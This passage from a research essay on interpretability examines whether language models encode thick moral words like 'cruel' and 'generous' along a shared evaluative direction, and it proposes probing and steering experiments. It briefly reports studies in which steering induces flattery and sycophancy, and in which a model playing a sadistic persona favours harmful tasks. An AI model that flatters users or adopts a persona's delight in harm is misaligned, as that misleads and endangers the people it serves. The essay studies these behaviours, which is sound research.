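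If the axis represents agreement, "cruel" might load on its negative end only because the model is about to answer "Negative" or reject a proposal to do something cruel. The loading should then change with the question. "Torturing prisoners is cruel" should be at the positive end, since the model accepts it. Researchers could test this with statements that vary truth and goodness independently:

| | Good news | Bad news |
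|---|---|---|
| True | Smallpox has been eradicated. | The 1918 influenza killed millions of people. |
| False | Malaria has been eradicated. | Smallpox still kills millions of people every year. |

An axis for goodness should separate the columns, and an axis for agreement should separate the rows. If the shared axis separated both, the sizes of the two differences would show how much goodness and agreement each contribute. Lu and colleagues' alphabet statements can't distinguish these cases, because none of them is good or bad news.

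### Praise, agreement and refusal

Language models seem to represent agreement and praise along different directions, even though both are positive responses. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used exchanges about arithmetic and simple facts, independently varying whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply flattered the user. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for agreement at every layer. Steering along the praise direction produced more flattery but hardly changed how often the model agreed.

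This is evidence against a single axis for every kind of positive response. However, the praise direction runs from replies without flattery to replies with it, which makes it a topic direction. A polarity direction, from "you are foolish" to "you are brilliant", might lie closer to the agreement direction.

The directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. An axis that looks like general agreement at one depth might therefore represent something narrower at another.

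A model's disapproval of a request can also be distinct from its refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that steering along a harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a different direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A model may therefore refuse to help with a cruel prank without its activations moving along the axis that represents the prank as bad.

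A direction may also represent something broader than its name. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction intended to isolate sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. Steering against it reduced the model's agreement with correct factual statements by 30 per cent when the prompts were neutrally worded.

Agreement is a less plausible explanation for the film-review directions, because Tigges and colleagues measured them at the adjective, where the model had no question to answer. It is a more plausible explanation for directions measured at the end of a prompt. Liga and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking for a choice between A and B, though their results were weaker in that test. A study of "cruel" could avoid much of the problem by measuring the hidden state at the word itself or at a later comma.

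### A direction for what the speaker prefers

A model might also place "cruel" at the negative end of an axis because the character it is playing dislikes cruelty. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They drew pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, had the model choose one from each pair to do, and used the choices to score how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden state at the end of the task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

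The direction tracks preferences that have nothing to do with morality. Adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt moved tasks about cheese higher along the direction, and across many such instructions, the shifts correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices. The direction also separated true statements from false ones, so it may overlap with the valence-assent axis.

Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in suffering. They used 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, and measured the hidden state after a reply that complied. The harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was an assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it was playing Kross. The researchers also trained a probe on vectors from a separate embedding model and tested it on the same conversations. The gap on that probe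 shrank from 3.23 points in the assistant role to 1.01 in the Kross role but didn't reverse, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The reversal is incomplete, which could mean that the direction mixes a fixed evaluation with the speaker's preference. If Kross liked harmful tasks as much as the assistant disliked them, the two results would imply a fixed part of −1.7 points and a part of 2.8 points that changes sign with the speaker. But Kross's preference may be weaker, and another character, who doesn't enjoy harm, also reduced the gap but didn't reverse it. Under the Kross prompt, the gap shrank but didn't reverse in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers measured its hidden state at the end of the user's request.

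Steering gives stronger evidence that the direction represents preference. When Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99 per cent. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1 per cent. The same direction controlled the choices of six other characters, including Kross. Adding it while Kross answered open-ended questions about himself raised his average rating for evil from 3.1 to 4.9, whereas a direction for moral goodness should have made him kinder. The ordinary assistant stayed at about 1 on the same scale.

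The direction might instead make the model follow its character instructions more closely. Gilg and colleagues argue against this because adding the direction to a harmless task made Kross more likely to choose that task, which is out of character for him.

These results do not fully generalise. In Qwen, steering at a strength similar to those that worked in Gemma changed choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering never changed them by more than 17 points. Transfer was also close to zero between Qwen's usual role and a version that the researchers had trained to be sadistic, so characters created by further training may not share the direction. Removing the direction from Gemma left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, which suggests that other directions can support the same choices.

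Probes trained separately for each character also had an average cosine of 0.09, even though each predicted the other characters' preferences to some extent. Gilg and colleagues note that probes with very different weights can still respond to the same feature. The weights also depend on how a probe compensates for unrelated features, as in Marks and Tegmark's example of truth. A low cosine between probes is therefore weak evidence about how many axes a model uses, as is a high correlation between positions.

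If the shared axis represents the speaker's preference, "cruel" should be at the negative end when the speaker is a nurse who hates cruelty and at the positive end when the speaker likes cruelty, even if both say "That was a cruel trick." If the axis represents goodness by ordinary standards, "cruel" should have a similar position in both conversations.

Even a complete reversal would leave open whether the axis represents what Kross enjoys or what he thinks is good. His instructions say that he knows he has no redeeming qualities, so he may enjoy cruelty while thinking it wrong. A miser character who believes generosity is a virtue but hates giving money away would help to separate these possibilities. For him, "generous" should be at the positive end of the axis if it represents what he thinks is good, and at the negative end if it represents what he enjoys.

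The speaker's role can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that information on the factual side of a direction at the start could be on the non-factual side by the end. This affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic information mostly kept its position. They suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. A test of "cruel" would therefore need to control the preceding text as well as the sentence containing the word.

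A model can also represent valence without using it to choose. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg, 2026) used steering to associate a positive or negative activation pattern with one of two otherwise meaningless "zones", then turned the steering off and let the model pick a zone. The hidden pattern predicted the choice even when the visible text was identical. This effect was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. A base model might therefore be a useful place to look for a valence or goodness axis that is less influenced by preference.

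### Whether things are going well

The axis might instead represent how well the model is doing at its current task. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a direction in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule, and subtracted the average hidden state before the dash from the average after it. The resulting direction points from not yet having satisfied the rule to having satisfied it.

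The direction also tracked confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, the model's position on the axis fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Positive steering made such changes less frequent, and negative steering made them more frequent. Positive steering also made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether its solution would be correct, and less likely to say "yes" when asked whether it would be incorrect. The axis therefore doesn't simply encode a coming "yes", a possibility that the valence-assent study didn't control for.

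The axis doesn't match ordinary goodness either. Among prompts from real users, the lowest on the axis included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*, and the highest included requests to extract figures from a document in a fixed format. Asking for a synopsis isn't bad, but the model may be less certain about what counts as a good one.

In the same conversations, Jiang and colleagues found a second direction that may be closer to goodness. This "boundary" axis runs from the paragraph where the player discovers the rule to the next paragraph, written after the first +1. They trained versions of the model to prefer particular words, such as "accordion", and checked how often each axis ranked the preferred word above the alternatives. After training, the value axis did this more often only when the word was in the model's own answer, while the boundary axis also did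 it more often when the word was in the user's list of options.

Steering an option upwards along the boundary axis also made the original model choose it more often (44 per cent of the time, up from 38), while steering along the value axis didn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents goodness in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval. This differs from moral goodness, because a user might approve of a cruel joke.

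If "cruel" loads on an axis for progress on a task, the word may mark a point where the model predicts that it will fail or displease the user. Having the model write a speech for a cruel villain would help to test this. A convincing speech should score high on the progress axis but low on an axis for the goodness of what the text describes. A wrong answer to a sum about children sharing sweets should score low on progress and high on goodness.

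Progress toward goals may be hard to separate from unpleasantness. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models with rewards and punishments in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The direction they found for punishment still aligned with negative emotions. Steering along it made models report feeling worse, doubt themselves, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. It had these effects even in models never trained on the maze, so the researchers think that training used a representation the models already had of how well they were doing relative to their goals.

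"Cruel" could load on that axis only because it brings suffering to mind, as "homeless" does. If the two words had similar positions on the axis when matched for unpleasantness, the position of "cruel" would not be evidence that the axis represents moral badness.

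## How to test cruel, generous and brave directly

No published study seems to have compared thin words with thick ones as classes inside a language model. Two 2026 studies come close, and reanalysing their material could give a quick first answer. A full test needs different word lists, because ordinary opposites such as generous and stingy differ in what they describe as well as in whether they praise or criticise.

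### The two closest studies

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) extended the earlier work on embedding matrices to the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states. They built 32 scales, each from ten antonym pairs. The good–bad scale uses thin pairs such as great–terrible, the beautiful–ugly scale is thick, and the soft–hard scale is mostly descriptive.

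The first three principal components of the 32 directions accounted for more than 45 per cent of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 9 per cent if the scales were unrelated. The first component was close to positive–negative evaluation, so the overlap found in embeddings continues into the middle layers. But Kozlowski and Boutyline didn't compare thick scales as a class with thin ones, and averaging ten pairs hides what is specific to each word. A first test would only need to keep the pairs separate.

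The other study has far more material on thick concepts. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (*From Stories to Features*, 2026) had two language models write roughly two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposites, including compassion and cruelty. Each story illustrating one opposite is matched with a story illustrating the other that starts from the same situation. The researchers subtracted the average hidden states for one opposite from those for the other to get one direction per pair of opposites, in six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

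The largest component shared by these directions accounted for 23 to 25 per cent of their squared length. Scherbakov and colleagues call this component valence. In Llama, the direction from breaking trust to earning it had a cosine of 0.90 with valence. To check the label, the researchers used a direction from one-star to five-star product reviews. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the average of all 1,036 directions, which is close to the valence component.

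That is a shared fraction of 0.09, and each direction comes from so many texts that chance can't explain much of the gap. The component may represent treating people well more than goodness in general, though reviews also differ from stories in style and subject. The stories are public, so a researcher could build a direction from thin words and measure how much of the compassion–cruelty difference lies along it.

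### Choosing words and sentences

A direct test needs four word lists. The lists below include only words that can describe a person, because Liga and colleagues found that a difference between people and things can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of judgement.

| Kind of pair | Examples | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | good/bad, great/terrible, excellent/awful | Build the direction |
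| Thick | kind/cruel, generous/stingy, brave/cowardly | Measure against it |
| Value-associated | healthy/ill, rich/homeless, rested/exhausted | Check whether the direction is only valence |
| Descriptive | seated/standing, bearded/clean-shaven | Show how large a loading arises without evaluation |

Each pair goes into a few hundred varied sentences, such as "The man who moved in upstairs is generous." Both words in a pair appear in the same sentences, so subtracting one hidden state from the other removes any effect the sentence has on both equally. "Right" and "wrong" need sentences about acts, since "the man upstairs is wrong" usually means he is mistaken. Liga and colleagues took two further precautions that would help here. They gave both versions of each pair the same number of tokens, and they wrote down their analyses before running any model on the new pairs.

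The researcher records the hidden state at the adjective and at the full stop. Scherbakov and colleagues found that, from an early layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, punctuation gave a clearer signal of a story's concept than content words did. This agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found for commas in film reviews.

The average difference between the thin words then gives the good–bad direction. This average must exclude thick words, or they would lie partly along the direction by construction. For each thick pair, the researcher averages the difference over the sentences, then calculates the loading and shared fraction of that average. Neither word in a descriptive pair is better than the other, so only the size of the pair's loading matters, not the sign.

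Measuring kind and cruel separately against neutral words could also reveal an asymmetry that "kind minus cruel" would hide. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, attribute the difference between positive and negative thick words to social norms about evaluative language, and a model could have learned the same difference.

### How close is close enough?

English has few thin adjectives, so the direction might rest on only 15 pairs. If each pair had a shared fraction of 0.2, the averages formula gives a cosine of only 0.79 between two averages, each of 15 thin pairs. A fair test would not expect thick words to agree with thin ones better than thin words agree with each other.

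Splitting each list in half shows how much agreement to expect. If r is the cosine between the averages of the two halves, the reliability of the full list is R = 2r/(1 + r), and

corrected cosine = measured cosine / √(R for thin × R for thick)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the thin and thick averages have a cosine of 0.60. The cosine between halves is 0.80 for the thin words and 0.70 for the thick words, which gives reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.82 and a corrected cosine of 0.70. Because this is below 1, the two averages would still differ even with unlimited pairs, which means that thick words as a group share something that thin words lack.

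A direction shared by these words could represent a kind of evaluation, but kindness, generosity and bravery also share descriptive features, such as accepting a loss or risk for someone else's sake. Testing more pairs of opposites wouldn't show which of these the direction represents.

### Peabody's sets of four

In 1967, Peabody published a way to separate the two, using sets of four trait words in which evaluation and description vary independently:

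| Description | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Spends freely | generous | extravagant |
| Holds on to money | thrifty | stingy |
| Takes risks | brave | reckless |
| Avoids risks | cautious | cowardly |

"Generous" and "extravagant" both describe people who part with money easily, so the words differ mostly in whether they praise or criticize. "Generous" and "thrifty" are both compliments, but they describe different behavior, so the difference between them is mostly descriptive.

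People judge the two aspects separately. Peabody (1968), in *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, used 14 pairs of scales built this way to study how Chinese and Filipino residents of the Philippines judged each other, Americans and Japanese. The two groups of raters tended to agree about what traits a group had but disagree about whether those traits were good. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, found they could rotate the three largest factors in seven data sets into general evaluation and two descriptive dimensions. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex*, found two similar descriptive factors in English and German, which they relate to assertiveness and to how tightly people control their impulses.

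"Cruel" is harder to test this way. Peabody explains in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984) that his 1967 study left out words whose evaluation and description he couldn't separate. These included words for affiliation, a group that probably contains "kind" and "cruel". English has no everyday word that praises someone for making others suffer. The nearest set might be "kind", "soft", "firm" and "cruel", but someone can be firm without hurting anyone. A test of "cruel" would therefore have to rely more on ordinary opposites, and its result would be less certain.

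### A worked example

Suppose a model has these hidden states for the four money words (the values are invented). The first number represents evaluation and the second represents spending. The third is there to show what happens if evaluation depends on the description.

| Word | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| extravagant | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| thrifty | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
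| stingy | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The evaluative differences are

generous − extravagant = (2, 0, 0.8)

thrifty − stingy = (2, 0, −0.8)

Spending cancels out of both differences, and the cosine between them is (4 − 0.64)/4.64, or 0.72. Their average, (2, 0, 0), is the part they share. Half the gap between them, (0, 0, 0.8), is the part of the evaluation that depends on the description. If good words and bad words differ in the first number, 86 per cent of each difference's squared length lies along the thin direction.

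The ordinary opposites give a different result. Generous minus stingy is (2, 2, 0). Only half of this lies along the thin direction, and the other half is description. The third number cancels out, so studies that use only opposites such as generous/stingy would miss this kind of evaluation however many sentences they used.

In a real model, the third number might not be evaluative. Generosity and stinginess affect other people, while extravagance and thrift are mostly about managing one's own money. A direction representing whether other people are affected would therefore produce the same pattern of signs. Sentences that specify who the money is spent on, such as "She is extravagant when she buys presents for her friends", would reduce this problem.

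With only four words, the peculiarities of each word also contribute to the third number. Repeating the calculation with charitable, wasteful, frugal and miserly would help, because the new set should give a similar third direction if the pattern reflects how evaluation works for spending and saving.

### Does the residual predict praise?

The next step is to subtract the thin direction from every hidden state and test whether the remainder still predicts how strongly a sentence praises or criticises someone. This requires new ratings from people who read the sentences, because existing ratings measure something slightly different. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses pleasantness ratings for 13,915 English words, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* uses 500 trait adjectives that people rated for social desirability, from −3 to +3.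 Being healthy is pleasant and desirable, but calling someone healthy isn't normally praise. These ratings are still useful for checking whether the remainder predicts praise better than pleasantness alone does.

Training one linear probe on all four money words would fail even in the invented model. Without the first number, the words become

| Word | Remainder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| generous | (1, 0.4) | praise |
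| extravagant | (1, −0.4) | criticism |
| thrifty | (−1, −0.4) | praise |
| stingy | (−1, 0.4) | criticism |

The two compliments are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two criticisms. But among the words for free spending, the last number separates praise from criticism perfectly, so it would be wrong to conclude that no evaluation is left.

The researcher should train each probe on words that describe the same behavior, some praising it and others criticizing it. For free spending, these could be generous and charitable against extravagant and wasteful. The researcher should test the probe on other words for free spending, such as open-handed and spendthrift, and then on words for saving, taking risks and avoiding risks. Shuffling the praise ratings within each word family, as Du and colleagues did with tone labels, would show how well the probe does by chance.

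How the probe transfers helps show what it detects. If it works for free spending but performs at chance elsewhere, that would suggest an evaluation specific to that family, or a descriptive difference between generosity and extravagance, such as whether the person can afford the spending. If it also works for bravery, the thin direction must have missed some evaluation that the families share. In the invented model, the probe would classify the saving words backwards, labelling "stingy" as praise and "thrifty" as criticism. This reversal would suggest a feature such as "affects other people", since separate evaluative parts should give results near chance.

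Written text could provide a further check. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) has a label for "thin morality", meaning a moral judgement that doesn't clearly refer to a particular concern such as care or loyalty. One example of this label calls someone "a good guy". The labels mark the kind of concern, so a researcher would still have to sort the posts into praise and criticism.

### Steering and its controls

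A probe may detect information that the model never uses, as Radwan and colleagues found for film reviews. Steering and ablation are needed to test whether the thin direction and the residual affect the model's judgements.

In the invented model, adding 2 to the first number of "stingy" gives (1, −1, 0.4), which is closest to "thrifty". After the same kind of change, a model that has read "Her uncle is stingy" should answer that the speaker approves of the uncle, but still that he rarely gives money away. If it answers that he gives money away freely, either the direction also carries description or the model has inferred generosity from approval. The reverse test is to remove the thin direction. If the model still treats "generous" as praise and "extravagant" as criticism, it must be using something else to distinguish them.

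The researcher can then steer the model along the residual direction for free spending. If this changes the model's verdict on an extravagant aunt but not on a reckless one, the model uses an evaluation that is at least partly specific to spending.

The intervention should change hidden states only at the word being rated, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did, so that it doesn't push the answer word directly. Steering during the answer may only change the model's vocabulary. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B strongly towards a concept, words typical of that concept rose from 1.9 to 4.0 per cent of its output, but the increase was only weakly related to how well the steering worked. To separate evaluation from agreement and preference, some questions should be reversed, such as by asking whether the speaker disapproves, and some should involve speakers who like cruelty.

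An essential control is to steer with random directions scaled to the same length as the real one, as Berg did in experiments on hidden valence. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B to stop it from complying with harmful requests, its average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered the score to 0.377, so merely disturbing the model could account for a third of the effect. A direction built from healthy/ill and rich/homeless would be a stricter control, since it should affect valence without expressing praise.

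Failure to steer is weaker evidence. The 70-billion-parameter model in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study was about a tenth as responsive as the 3-billion one, even on the scale being steered. Training also makes some changes easier than others. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a model already trained to be dependable could not become much more so, and was very hard to steer toward self-interest. A chat model might refuse to praise cruelty whatever its hidden states represent, so the test should include a base model.

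### Matching results to the four arrangements

The table gives the result that each arrangement predicts for evaluative differences such as generous minus extravagant.

| Arrangement | Position relative to the thin direction | Praise predicted from the residual | Effect of removing the thin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | Along it, apart from word peculiarities | In no family | Verdicts disappear in every family |
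| One axis plus a separate part for each word | Partly along it | For the trained word in new sentences, not for other words | Verdicts weaken but remain |
| Several correlated axes | Partly along it, to different degrees | Within a family and in related ones | Verdicts weaken more in some families than in others |
| No common axis | No closer to it than descriptive pairs | Within a family only, if its words share an axis | Little more than removing a random direction |

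A researcher can measure near-synonyms such as "brave" and "courageous" to judge how much of a difference between words comes from their individual quirks. Even if there were a single evaluative axis, "generous" minus "extravagant" would have a residual at least as large as the difference between two such synonyms.

### What could go wrong

Favourable words may be more common than unfavourable ones, and the thin direction would then partly represent frequency. If so, common and rare words with the same meaning would differ along it. *Personality Trait Descriptors* (Condon, Coughlin and Weston) gives familiarity and frequency figures for 2,818 trait adjectives, which would help in matching the favourable and unfavourable lists for frequency. Prefixes such as "un-" cause a similar problem, which neutral pairs such as buttoned/unbuttoned can reveal.

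*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) shows how misleading a common component can be. It compares the changes in hidden states after training a model towards each of 24 traits. All 276 cosines between these changes were positive, largely because of an effect that all the training runs shared. With that effect removed, traits expected to be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs.

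People use "kind" and "cruel" in many of the same sentences, so a model may place them close together. This may be happening if "kind" is no further from "cruel" than from "gentle". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) finds that in Pythia, a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms at the embedding layer disappeared in later layers when the words appeared without context. A small evaluative difference could still exist, because the similarity between whole word vectors also depends on everything else the words have in common. Using full sentences and comparing layers would help to detect that difference.

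Poor agreement between halves of the data is the sign of too few pairs. Scherbakov and colleagues found that two directions built from separate sets of eight stories for each opposite had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. By the averages formula, this implies a shared fraction of 7 to 10 per cent for single differences. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, which matches what they measured.

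**Unstable probes.** A probe can be accurate even when its direction is unstable. The eight-story directions differed considerably from one another, yet they already ranked a new story correctly against one for the opposite concept 81 to 93 per cent of the time. The test should therefore also report how stable each direction is across different words and sentences.

If healthy/ill and rich/homeless load on the axis as strongly as pairs of thick terms with the same pleasantness ratings, the axis represents valence rather than evaluation. Matched words from Reuter and colleagues' lists, such as sunny and honest, allow a finer check. But "a sunny person" means a cheerful one, so this check needs sentences in which readers agree that value-associated words like "sunny" aren't compliments.
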